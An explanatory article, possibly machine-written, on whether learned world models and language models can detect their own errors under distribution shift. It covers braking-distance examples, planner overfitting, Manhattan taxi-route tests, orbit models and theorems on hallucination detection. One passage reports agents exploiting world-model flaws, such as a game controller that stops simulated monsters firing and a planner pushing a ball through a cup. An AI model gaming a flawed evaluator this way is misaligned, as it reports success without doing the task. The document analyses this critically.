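# Can a Model Check Its Own World Model in Unfamiliar Situations?

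## What a world model is and what checking it means

A world model is the part of a learning system that predicts how a situation will develop and how an action would change it. Robots and driving software use world models to compare possible actions before taking one. Because a system learns its world model from limited experience, the model can be wrong in situations that experience didn't cover, and the system may not detect the error. Researchers have tried several warning signs: how unusual the input is, how uncertain the model is, how much confidence it states, whether its answer changes when it checks again, and whether its prediction comes true. These signs measure different things, and most can miss errors in the model.

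### Explicit and implicit world models

An explicit world model is a function trained specifically to predict how the world changes. It is usually written p(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists dependence on the action as one of the properties that distinguish a world model from a generic predictor, because a model that takes an action as input can predict what would happen if a car turned left instead of right. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) counts any approximation of the true transition probabilities as a world model, provided its error stays below some bound.

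Many current world models make their predictions in a latent state, a compressed numerical description of the situation. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early, simple version for video games. One network compresses each frame into a short list of numbers. A second predicts the next list from the current list, the action and a memory of earlier steps. A third, very small network chooses the actions. Compression saves computation but discards information. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. If a driving model's latent state keeps the lanes and the other cars but drops a faint sheen on the asphalt, no later stage can recover the sheen from that state.

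A language model has no built-in transition function, since its developers trained it to predict text. But it will answer questions such as how far a car slides on ice, and its answers to many such questions together amount to predictions about states and actions, which make up an implicit world model.

Richens and colleagues prove that agents of a certain kind must have one. Their environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can pursue goals of up to n successive steps, and its chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

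|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, the agent faces either-or goals. Its choice shows which option is more likely to succeed, and enough of these choices give a close estimate of the probability. A second theorem shows that this method recovers nothing useful from agents that optimise only the immediate outcome. Language models working in the open world fit the first theorem's assumptions loosely at best, so that theorem is only suggestive for them.

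The bound is weak for rare events. With n = 50 and δ = 0.1, it allows an error of 0.021 on a transition whose true probability is 0.01, so even a very competent agent could have a model in which the transition never happens. Richens and colleagues also conclude that an imperfect agent need not learn unlikely transitions.

### Black ice and a pink road

A hypothetical driving model predicts braking distance from camera images and has been trained only on dry roads. Braking distance is v² / (2 · μ · g), where v is the speed, μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 m/s². From 50 km/h, the car stops in about 14 m on dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.7, but needs about 98 m on black ice with a coefficient of 0.1. Black ice is thin and transparent, so the camera image resembles thousands of training images, and the model predicts 14 m. If somebody painted a dry road pink without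 changing its grip, the road would look like nothing in the training images, but the model's prediction of 14 m would be correct.

The training distribution is the mix of situations from which the training data came, including how often each kind turns up. A distribution shift is a difference between that mix and the one the system meets in use. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that comes from a different distribution than the training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, sort shifts by what changes, with x for the input and y for the right answer:

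- Covariate shift: p(x) changes and p(y | x) does not, as when a vision model that learned from daytime images goes to work at night.
- Label shift: p(y) changes, so some classes become more or less frequent, while each class looks the same as before.
- Concept shift: the inputs stay the same and the right answer for them changes.

The pink road is a covariate shift. Black ice is closer to a concept shift, since the same picture now goes with a different braking distance.

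*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction for agents that learn from reward. A sensory anomaly changes only what the agent observes, while a semantic anomaly changes the transition function. The paper's example of a semantic anomaly is altered gravity. Hodge and colleagues mention altered tyre friction, which is nearly the black-ice case. The label depends on what the model's state contains. Ice amounts to a change in the laws of braking if the state has no entry for friction, but if it has one, ice is just a rare value of that entry and the laws are unchanged.

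Familiarity and correctness are separate properties, then, and they combine in four ways. Snow, with a friction of 0.2, fills the remaining cell.

| | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Input looks familiar** | Dry asphalt: predicted 14 m, actual 14 m | Black ice: predicted 14 m, actual 98 m |
| **Input looks unfamiliar** | Pink road: predicted 14 m, actual 14 m | Snow: predicted 14 m, actual 49 m |

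Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make this separation for image classifiers. A monitor that rejects the pink road reduces availability because the car stops for no reason, while one that accepts black ice reduces safety. To measure the effect on safety, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, which flags every OOD image and nothing else, on 27 test sets and two network designs. The easiest OOD images for such a detector show classes that the network never learned, since the network is always wrong about them. Even in test sets with these images, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors, and it caught a smaller share in test sets with distorted or adversarial images.

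They also show that there is no sharp boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. When they brightened test pictures step by step, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, and no step is the obvious place to start calling the pictures OOD.

Familiarity is still worth measuring. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model on 200 simulated control tasks and found that its errors were concentrated where training data were sparse. Three signals internal to the model each had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.80 with its prediction error. In their setting, most cases fall in the table's asphalt and snow cells, and black ice is the exception. But the sequences used to calculate that correlation came from the same tasks as the training data, so it is better evidence about sparsely covered parts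 of familiar tasks than about a hidden variable such as friction. Hansen and Wang also describe a failure that moves a case from one row of the table to the other. When the model is given an unseen maze, its encoder and decoder can redraw it with the walls of a maze from training, and every later stage then works on a familiar scene.

### Three things to compare a prediction with

Checking a prediction means comparing it with the model's other outputs, its training data, or what happens in the world.

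Comparing a prediction with the model's other outputs is the easiest check, because it can be done before the car moves. If the driving model predicts a braking distance of 14 m from 50 km/h and 12 m from 60 km/h, at least one figure is wrong, since braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Predictions of 14 m and 20 m would pass this check, even on ice, where the actual distances would be longer. Using several separately trained models (an ensemble) provides more predictions to compare, but if all of them were trained on dry roads, they may all predict 14 m on ice.

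Comparing a model's predictions with its training data reveals where the model failed to fit that data. One network in the experiments by Guérin and colleagues misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and checking its outputs against the labels identifies all of them. On black ice, however, the same comparison appears to confirm a wrong prediction, because the image resembles dry-road images and the cars in those records stopped after about 14 m.

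Here the model and its data share the error, so neither of these comparisons can reveal it. Imagine two worlds with identical records of dry-road braking. In one, the road ahead has good grip, and in the other it is ice that looks the same. The same records produce the same model, so any check that uses only the model, the records and the camera image gives the same result in both worlds, and that result is wrong in one of them. The two worlds differ in how the car slows down when it brakes.

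The argument needs two qualifications. Training data record past outcomes, so training does compare the model with the world, but only for the places and times where somebody collected the data. Also, a situation is familiar or unfamiliar only in terms of what the onboard sensors measure. Given a thermometer reading of −3 °C, a model trained in summer would flag the icy road as unusual, but it would also flag every cold, dry road.

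Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) met this limit in practice in *MEND*. Their detector learns from real transitions which next states are plausible, then scores the predictions of a latent world model. It reached an AUROC of 0.80 and 0.69 on two simulated navigation tasks. (AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random wrong prediction above a random correct one; 0.5 is guessing.) The detector is suited to catching impossible states, such as an agent that has passed through a wall. They conclude that no corrector can distinguish a predicted state from the truth if that state is possible but is not the one that follows. A car at rest after 14 m is a possible state, so the same limit would apply if that prediction were wrong.

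When the part that predicts and the part that evaluates share representations and data, both can fail together. Wang and colleagues call this common-mode failure, a term from engineering.

### Why errors cost a planner more

A wrong braking distance does limited harm if it is only shown on a display, but it can do more harm in a planner. The planner runs the model forward over many steps, feeding each prediction into the next, and picks the action sequence with the best predicted result.

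*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) identifies two sources of error in such a chain, an imperfect model and, after the first step, inaccurate input. The two interact when the driving model predicts speed and position in small steps while the car brakes on ice. After one second, the predicted position is 3 m short of the real one. After two seconds, the predicted car has stopped at 14 m, while the real car has travelled 26 m and is still doing 43 km/h. The error in position grows with the square of the time because each step computes the distance from a speed that is already too low. In one of the navigation tasks of Alrasheed and colleagues, the average error of the latent prediction rose from 1.77 after one step to 2.83 after nine.

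Errors can also build up over a long imagined episode until the world model predicts success where the real attempt fails. A robot trained on such episodes learns the wrong behavior. To limit this error, *WoVR* (2026), a method for training robots inside a world model, starts its imagined episodes close to the decisive moments of a task.

Search makes model errors more harmful because, among plans of similar real value, a planner tends to select the one that the model overrates. Suppose the driving system can take an icy bridge or a slower road that is certainly dry. The model treats the bridge as dry, so the planner chooses it. If the model instead underrated a road, the car would lose some time by avoiding it, and the error might never be discovered. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "planner overfitting"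 for cases where the system optimises parts of its behaviour to exploit errors in its model.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside a learned model of a video game in which the player dodges fireballs and is scored on survival time. The controller found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing. It survived an average of 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 time steps in the model, but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player who moves at random (210). When they made the model's predictions more random, the trick became harder to use, and the best setting gave 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game.

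*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) reports that a model's average accuracy, measured by mean squared error, is a poor guide to how well a planner will do with it. In one task, swinging a ball into a cup, the planner tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. A model can be accurate nearly everywhere else and still fail in such a task, because the planner seeks out the spot where the model is wrong.

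In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) found that one of their models predicted that a robot gripper would pick up a cube it had missed. Searching for a better plan cannot fix this error, because the model already predicts that the plan will work. To correct the model, they ran the planner in the test environment, recorded what happened, including the failures, and then retrained the model on the recordings. The planner's success rate rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with that model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another.

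### Which signal, and when

For a car, that order of events may be unacceptable. When the driver brakes on black ice, the car slows by about 1 m/s every second, where the model predicted almost 7. If the obstacle is 40 m away, this discrepancy shows the error too late, because the car needs 98 m to stop. A warning 100 m before the obstacle would be enough, provided that it did not also sound on every pink road. The question is therefore which signal separates the cells where the prediction is correct from the cells where it is wrong, and whether that signal is available early enough to act on.

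## Accurate predictions from a wrong world model

A system can always check its past predictions, but their accuracy doesn't guarantee that its world model is right. A driving model that ignores ice and one that allows for it predict the same stopping distances on dry roads, so even thousands of correct predictions on dry roads favour neither. Statisticians use the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many models that fit the same data equally well.

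Ptolemy's Earth-centred system accurately predicted where the Moon would appear in the sky. But as Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) recall in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, it also implied that the Moon was twice as far from the Earth at some times as at others. The Moon would then look twice as wide at its closest as at its farthest, which it never does, but nobody could find that error by checking positions alone.

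### Directions without a street map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, looked for this kind of error in Manhattan, where they knew the true map. They represented it as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets and took pickup and dropoff points from taxi rides. They computed routes between such points and wrote each one as a sequence of tokens: the origin, the destination, a compass direction for every turn and an end marker. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token in these sequences without giving them a map.

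One training set contained 2.9 million shortest paths, another 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, and the third 91 million random walks. For the noisy paths, the researchers varied the street lengths at random, much as traffic varies travel times.

All three models did very well by the usual measures. For pairs of origin and destination that were not in the training data, they proposed valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and the shortest-path model proposed the shortest possible route 97% of the time. The models' top prediction for the next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, identified the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases.

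Predicting legal next moves is weak evidence that a model has recovered the rules, however. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move unless that column is full. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, its move is legal in more than 99% of positions. A model can therefore predict next steps almost perfectly without having come close to recovering the rules, although perfect prediction would prove that it had recovered them.

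Their own tests examine longer sequences of moves. They are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which covers systems with finitely many states and fixed rules. For any two different states in such a system, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other, but that sequence may be long. In the taxi data, a state consists of the current intersection and the destination.

- The compression test takes two different routes that lead to the same state. The same continuations are legal after both, so the model should accept the same ones. (It "accepts" a continuation if it gives each turn in it a probability above 1%.)
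- The distinction test takes routes that lead to different states and asks whether the model finds the continuations that are legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these that it finds, and precision is the share of the differences it draws that are real.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 10% | 35% | 20% |
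| Noisy shortest paths | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The low recall of the two shortest-path models could occur even with a flawless map, because a perfect imitator of shortest paths would give almost no probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction. The compression scores are harder to explain this way, because the best route onward from a corner does not depend on how the car got there.

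To reconstruct the map implied by a model's routes, the researchers sampled routes between 6,400 pairs of points and drew the streets those routes required. Their algorithm kept every intersection in its true place and used real streets wherever it could. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets with impossible orientations, such as one labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. As a control, the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's own error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors alone do not explain the false streets.

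### What detours reveal

The researchers then added detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the model's turn with another legal one, and the model had to continue from there. A random detour could be any legal turn, while an adversarial detour was the legal turn the model ranked lowest. A valid route to the destination always remained. The table gives the share of the model's routes that were valid, with standard errors of up to five percentage points.

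| Training routes | Type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Random walks | Adversarial | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

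Routes in the shortest-path training set average about 41 tokens, so a 1% chance of a detour at each step puts at least one detour into roughly a third of them. About a third of routes failed, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), a news article about the study, suggests that random walks produced a sturdier model because random data show a wider variety of next steps. Shortest paths contain no wrong turns, so that training data had no examples of recovering from one. The random-walk set was also about 30 times as large as the shortest-path set, and its model had 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 89 million for the shortest-path model. But size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The noisy-path model was as large as the random-walk model and had ten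 times as many training routes as the shortest-path model, yet it handled detours no better than the shortest-path model did.

The same pattern appeared in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves on it, while one trained on synthetic games kept playing almost perfectly. Strong players avoid bad moves, so their games leave out the positions those moves lead to.

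### Does a navigator need a map?

One might object that these models don't need an accurate map to be useful. If a passenger wants directions and 99% of them are valid, a few nonexistent flyovers in the model's map do no harm. The objection has a long history in robotics. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent that keeps reacting to what it perceives needs no internal model.

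The objection holds for a navigator that never leaves its planned route. That condition is narrow, since a detour changes only one turn and leaves the destination, streets and rules the same. Brooks's argument doesn't help here either, because his agent could look at a street sign, while the taxi model has to work out its position from the list of turns.

This result fits Richens and colleagues' theorem that broadly competent agents must have a world model. An agent that can complete direct trips but none with a stop on the way has a failure rate δ of 1, and the theorem's error bound then allows any map. But failing at some goals doesn't prove that an agent lacks a world model. In their experiments, the researchers recovered accurate transition probabilities from agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability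 and Stochasticity* extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as language models usually do, although the estimates from such agents are less accurate.

The random-walk model gives the objection some support. It failed the compression test for half of the states but still produced 97% valid routes when half of its turns were random. So a partly incoherent map can be good enough for a lot of driving. How good it has to be depends on how far the car may stray.

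### Orbits without gravity

The taxi tests evaluate a finished model on one task. A year later, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined how a trained model generalizes when it learns a new task. A learner with only a few examples has to guess the remaining cases, and its inductive bias is its tendency to favor some guesses over others. The paper's inductive-bias probe trains a model further on many small artificial datasets in which the answer depends only on the true state. It then checks whether the model's new predictions agree for inputs in the same state and differ for inputs in different states.

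Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions on new systems were nearly perfect, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² > 0.9999). Newton's law gives the force behind these orbits as F = G·m₁·m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the model further to predict this force, then searched for the formula that best described its answers. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and three did not include the distance at all. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law in all five samples, so the task was feasible.

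They also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, and asked them for the remaining force values. Most of the answers were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, and the prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces.

Experiments with Othello suggest that such models instead learn just enough about the board to tell which moves are legal, which is all that next-move prediction requires. When the researchers trained a model to output the board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. This partial knowledge was still useful, because earlier training on game moves raised a transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more pieces from 75% to 96%.

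*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the orbit failure to how the data was fed to the model. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the model started training with no information about which positions were close together. Even after training, its internal representation of a circular orbit was four blurred clouds. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, which stopped small errors from growing into large ones.

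Then they varied how many past positions the model could use. With 100 positions, a probe could read the shape of the planet's ellipse from the model's activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). They call the first a Keplerian world model, because Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and the second Newtonian, because Newton explained them by a force. Training on the same orbits can therefore produce either model, and the Keplerian one predicted future positions better because it was less sensitive to noise.

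The difference would matter if something knocked the planet off course. A model that fits an ellipse to 100 past positions would keep using points from the old orbit, while one that computes the force from the last two positions would soon follow the new orbit. Liu and colleagues expect mechanistic models to generalise better, but they present this as speculation. Their probes also show only that the network contains the information. In the taxi study, a probe found the right intersection 99% of the time in a model that failed half of the compression tests.

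### Training for a more consistent model

A transformer can look back at its entire input at every step, so ordinary training does not force it to represent two routes to the same corner with the same internal state. Teoh and colleagues add pressure to do so during training by having a small second network predict the transformer's next internal state from its current one and the next token. They prove that if this prediction and the usual next-token prediction are both exact, the internal state contains everything in the history that is relevant to the future. But the state may also contain other information, so the theorem does not guarantee that two routes to the same corner end in the same state.

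They tested the method on the random-walk taxi data, training for six passes instead of the original study's one. With random detours at 75% of steps, 85% of an ordinary transformer's routes were valid, compared with 95% of their model's. Their model also scored higher on compression, at 71% compared with 65%, and its recovered map had fewer false streets, most of them local. The original random-walk model produced 74% valid routes and scored 50% on compression, so longer training may account for much of the improvement over it. A transformer trained to predict several tokens ahead also produced 95% valid routes, but scored only 64% on compression.

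Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, explain how predicting several tokens ahead can go wrong. Suppose the training data contain two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. A model also trained to predict two steps ahead learns that A leads to E in two steps, and that C and D each lead to E in one. In their small linear model, this strengthened the step from A to D, which never occurs in the data. Their remedy ties each long-range prediction to the internal state the model reaches when it follows the real path.

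On the shortest-path taxi data, the remedy brought small gains on two of three measures. With detours at 1% of steps, valid routes rose from 69% to 73% and compression from 11% to 14%, but distinction precision fell from 36% to 29%. With ordinary training, the random-walk model in the original study produced 99% valid routes at the same detour rate. For this task, at least, the choice of routes in the training data seems to matter far more than the training method.

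### A clean record gives no warning

Without detours, the three original taxi models had success rates of 99%, 96% and 99%. With detours at 10% of steps, the rates were 8%, 3% and 100%. A self-check based on ordinary trips would give all three models nearly the same score, and more trips of the same kind would only increase confidence in that score. For the orbits, choosing by accuracy would even favour the model that fits ellipses over the one that computes forces.

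The tests that did separate the models relied on knowledge from outside them. Vafa and colleagues needed the real street map to choose two routes that end at the same corner. The inductive-bias probe needs a candidate world model for comparison, and Liu and colleagues had to know that force was the quantity to look for. A navigation system that had a correct map could use it for directions instead of testing its own model against it. Testing with detours requires less outside knowledge, because someone only has to take an unplanned turn and see whether the next street in the directions exists.

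## What can be proved about checking without feedback

A wrong turn reveals a false street when someone is there to notice the error. Many systems in use have no such observer, only their training data and new inputs without the right answers. Learning theorists have proved several results about what such a system can learn about its own accuracy, but most of these results depend on assumptions that cannot be confirmed from the system's data.

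### The same inputs, two error rates

Suppose a car has to tell slippery roads from grippy ones only by whether the surface shines. In the training data, half of the roads are slippery. Of the slippery roads, 90% shine, and so do 30% of the grippy ones. The car's classifier labels a road "slippery" exactly when it shines. It is wrong on the 10% of slippery roads that don't shine and the 30% of grippy roads that do, so its error rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%.

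Some months later, 84% of the roads the car drives on are shiny, up from 60% in training. Nobody has measured their grip. The classifier's new error depends on why more roads are shiny.

Under covariate shift, shiny roads are still slippery 75% of the time and matte roads 12.5% of the time. The error is then 0.84 × 25% + 0.16 × 12.5% = 23%. Under label shift, slippery roads have become more common, perhaps because winter has come, but 90% of slippery roads and 30% of other roads are still shiny. The share q of slippery roads must satisfy 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.84, so q is 90%. The error is then 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%.

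| | Training data | New data, covariate shift | New data, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads that shine | 60% | 84% | 84% |
| Shiny roads that are slippery | 75% | 75% | 96% |
| Matte roads that are slippery | 12.5% | 12.5% | 56% |
| Classifier's error | 20% | 23% | 12% |

As with the dry road and the ice that looks like it, the car's data are the same in both cases, so any estimate based only on those data must be wrong in at least one. If the relationship between shine and grip can also change, any error rate is possible. A city could have glossy asphalt with excellent grip and matte roads covered in ice, and the classifier would be wrong every time.

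Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this limit is general. They assume the checking method has the full labelled training distribution p_s(x, y) and the full distribution of new inputs p_t(x). Their Proposition 1 shows that, when nothing further is known about the classifier, its accuracy on the new data is identifiable (can be determined from the available information) if and only if these distributions and the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible p_t(y | x), the rule that links new inputs to right answers.

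If only one rule is possible, averaging the classifier's errors under that rule gives its accuracy. Conversely, if two rules, A and B, both fit all the information the method has but differ on some inputs, we can build a classifier that outputs 0 wherever A makes class 1 more likely than B does, and 1 wherever A makes it less likely. This classifier makes more errors if A is true than if B is true. The method has the same information in both cases, so it cannot determine the classifier's accuracy.

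As a corollary, no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. In the paper's example, where the two classes form overlapping bell curves, covariate shift and label shift imply different errors for every classifier.

The condition about the classifier matters. A classifier that picks between two classes by tossing a fair coin is right half the time under any rule, so its accuracy is known in advance. This exception is of little use, because nobody would want to use such a classifier.

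In this setting, checking an answer is generally no easier than finding it, because anything that determines the accuracy of every classifier also determines which classifier is best. In the shiny roads example, the best policy under label shift is to call every road slippery, which gives an error of 10%, while under covariate shift the original classifier remains the best. A better detector of unfamiliar inputs would not help, since the theorem already assumes perfect knowledge of how the inputs have changed.

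With the right assumption, the new error is simple to estimate as the weighted share of errors on the training examples. Each example's weight is p_t(x)/p_s(x) under covariate shift and p_t(y)/p_s(y) under label shift. For the shiny roads, covariate shift gives a weight of 1.4 to shiny examples and 0.4 to matte ones. The method fails for a pink road, because p_s(x) is zero and there is no training example to reweight. Garg and colleagues therefore define covariate shift to require that every new input could also have appeared in training. Conformal prediction, which turns past errors into a guaranteed average error rate, also needs an assumption about how new cases relate to old ones.

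### An estimate that often works

Despite the theorem, Garg and colleagues offer a practical method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC). It starts with labelled examples from the training distribution that the model did not train on. If the model gets 200 out of 1,000 wrong, ATC sets a confidence threshold so that exactly 200 of the predictions fall below it. It then applies the same threshold to new, unlabelled inputs. If 350 out of 1,000 predictions fall below it, the estimated error is 35%.

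They tested ATC on image and text classifiers under many shifts. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they used natural shifts such as newly collected pictures, and ATC's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Estimates from averaging the model's confidence were off by 6.0 points, and estimates from measuring how often two separately trained networks disagreed were off by 6.2.

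The estimates were much worse when familiar classes contained unfamiliar members, as when a network trained on some breeds of dog has to recognise others. In one dataset of living things, the estimates were off by an average of 4.2 points for kinds the network had trained on and 11.4 for new kinds. In a dataset of objects, the average error rose from 10.3 to 18.3. ATC still beat the other methods there, but an estimate that may be 18 points off is a weak basis for trusting a model.

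A small mathematical model shows why the threshold can still work after a shift. Each input has a reliable feature and a shortcut feature that usually points to the right class. A linear classifier that relies on both makes all its errors in the group where the shortcut points to the wrong class. If a shift changes only the size of this group, the same threshold still gives the right error rate. But if the values of the reliable feature also move closer to the boundary between the classes, ATC overestimates the accuracy.

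Every such method relies on an assumption, stated or not. If the shiny-road classifier's confidence matched the training data, it would be 75% on shiny roads and 87.5% on matte ones, and averaging it would give an estimated error of 23%. That estimate is correct under covariate shift but nearly double the true error under label shift. ATC would give the old accuracy on black ice, because black ice looks like dry asphalt.

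### Learning from true statements only

The taxi models in the previous section learned only from routes along real streets. None of those routes contradicted a nonexistent flyover in a model's map, because a street missing from the data may still exist. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a general form of this problem: whether a program that has seen only true statements can tell if a language model produces false ones.

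The setup is a game between a detector and an adversary. A "language" is the set of all statements that are true in one possible world, and the detector knows a list of candidate languages, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. The adversary secretly chooses one of them, K, as the language of the real world, and also chooses G, the set of everything the language model can output. It then reveals the statements in K one at a time, in any order that eventually includes each of them. The detector can check whether a given statement belongs to a candidate language or to G. After each step, it outputs a verdict on whether G contains anything false. It succeeds if, whatever the adversary chose, all its verdicts are correct from some finite step on.

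Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector exists for a collection of worlds if and only if the collection is identifiable in the limit. This means that a learner who sees the same true statements can settle on the right world after finitely many steps. The notion comes from E. Mark Gold's 1967 work on how children learn language.

An identifier is easy to turn into a detector. At step t, the detector checks the first t statements in a list of all statements and raises an alarm if the model can output one that is false in the world the identifier currently guesses. Once the guess is right, the detector eventually reaches any false statement the model can output.

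To go the other way, the learner has to discard the wrong worlds. Some lack a true statement, and the learner drops them when that statement appears. Others contain all the true statements and some false ones, so no true statement will ever contradict them. To rule these out, the learner gives the detector each candidate world as if it were a language model's output, and drops the candidate if the detector finds something false. Eventually, the first world on the list that survives both tests is the right one.

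Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the game with multiples. World Lᵢ contains the multiples of i. If the real world is L₂, the even numbers, a model that outputs the multiples of 4 never hallucinates, while one that outputs the multiples of 3 does. They mistakenly say that no detector exists for this collection. The number i must eventually appear, and from then on the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen is i. The learner can therefore identify the world, so by their theorem a detector exists.

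Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025) describe a collection of worlds that does defeat every detector in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*. In one world every integer is true, and in each of the others exactly one integer is false. They prove that no learner can identify these worlds, and their argument also works directly against a detector. Suppose the model outputs every integer, and the adversary reveals the integers in order but holds back 7. If 7 is false, the model hallucinates, so the detector must eventually raise the alarm. When it does, the adversary reveals 7 and starts holding back another number. If this goes on forever, every integer appears, so the model never hallucinated, yet the detector has raised the alarm infinitely often. If the detector stops raising the alarm, the adversary never reveals the number it is holding back, and the detector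 is wrong from then on.

The two collections differ in a property that Dana Angluin identified in 1980. A collection is identifiable exactly when each world in it has a "tell-tale", a finite set of that world's statements that no smaller world in the collection contains in full. The number i alone is a tell-tale for the multiples of i. The world of all integers has no tell-tale, because for any finite set of integers, a smaller world in the collection contains them all and some other integer is false in it.

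Charikar and colleagues consider learners that can make several guesses at once. For the integers, two guesses are enough to eventually include the right world: "all are true" and "all are true except the first one not yet seen". This doesn't help a detector, because the two guesses imply opposite verdicts on a model that outputs every integer. Having the true statements arrive at random, rather than in an order chosen by an adversary, doesn't help either. The probability of a wrong identification then falls exponentially for identifiable collections, but for other collections no learner can guarantee that it falls to zero.

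The force of this negative result depends on how many worlds are possible. Gold showed, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) recounts, that any finite collection of languages is identifiable. He also showed that a collection containing every finite language and at least one infinite language is not. A detector that could narrow the possibilities to a finite list would therefore avoid the result, but there would have to be a reason to believe that the list includes the actual world.

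The game also assumes that every true statement will eventually appear, which helps the detector. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) drops this assumption and lets the adversary reveal any infinite subset of the true statements. Even the multiples then become a problem for a detector. Suppose it sees only multiples of 4, and the model outputs all even numbers. These observations fit both L₂ and L₄, but the model is right if the real world is L₂ and hallucinates if it is L₄. Real text omits many truths, so this version is closer to a language model's situation.

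### What labelled falsehoods add

Karbasi and colleagues then change one rule so that the adversary lists every statement, true or false, with a correct label. With this change, a detector exists for every countable collection of worlds. It only has to check whether the model can output any statement labelled false. If the model hallucinates, one of its false statements eventually appears in the list, and the detector catches it. A model that never hallucinates can't output any statement labelled false, so it never triggers a false alarm.

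This detector needs no world model of its own, because the labels supply all its information about what is false. An alarm is conclusive, but the absence of one may only mean that the relevant statement hasn't come up yet. The theorem sets no time limit, so a user could wait for years without knowing whether the verdict was final.

The framework assumes that the model receives no prompts, every statement is either true or false, the labels contain no mistakes, and the detector has unlimited computing power. Karbasi and colleagues argue that these simplifications strengthen the negative result, since detection that fails under ideal conditions should be harder in practice. By the same reasoning, the simplifications weaken the positive result, because nobody can label every statement and human raters make errors. Karbasi and colleagues see the positive result as support for training with human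 feedback, but it doesn't cover noisy labels or how many labels a detector needs.

The standard of success is also very strict. G counts as a hallucinating model if it makes even one false statement among billions of true ones, and the detector must be right about every possible model. The theorem does not rule out a detector that catches 90% of the errors a particular model makes on a particular kind of question. Karbasi and colleagues mention the milder goal of detecting whether the share of false statements exceeds some threshold, but leave it to future work.

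### Certifying a batch of inputs

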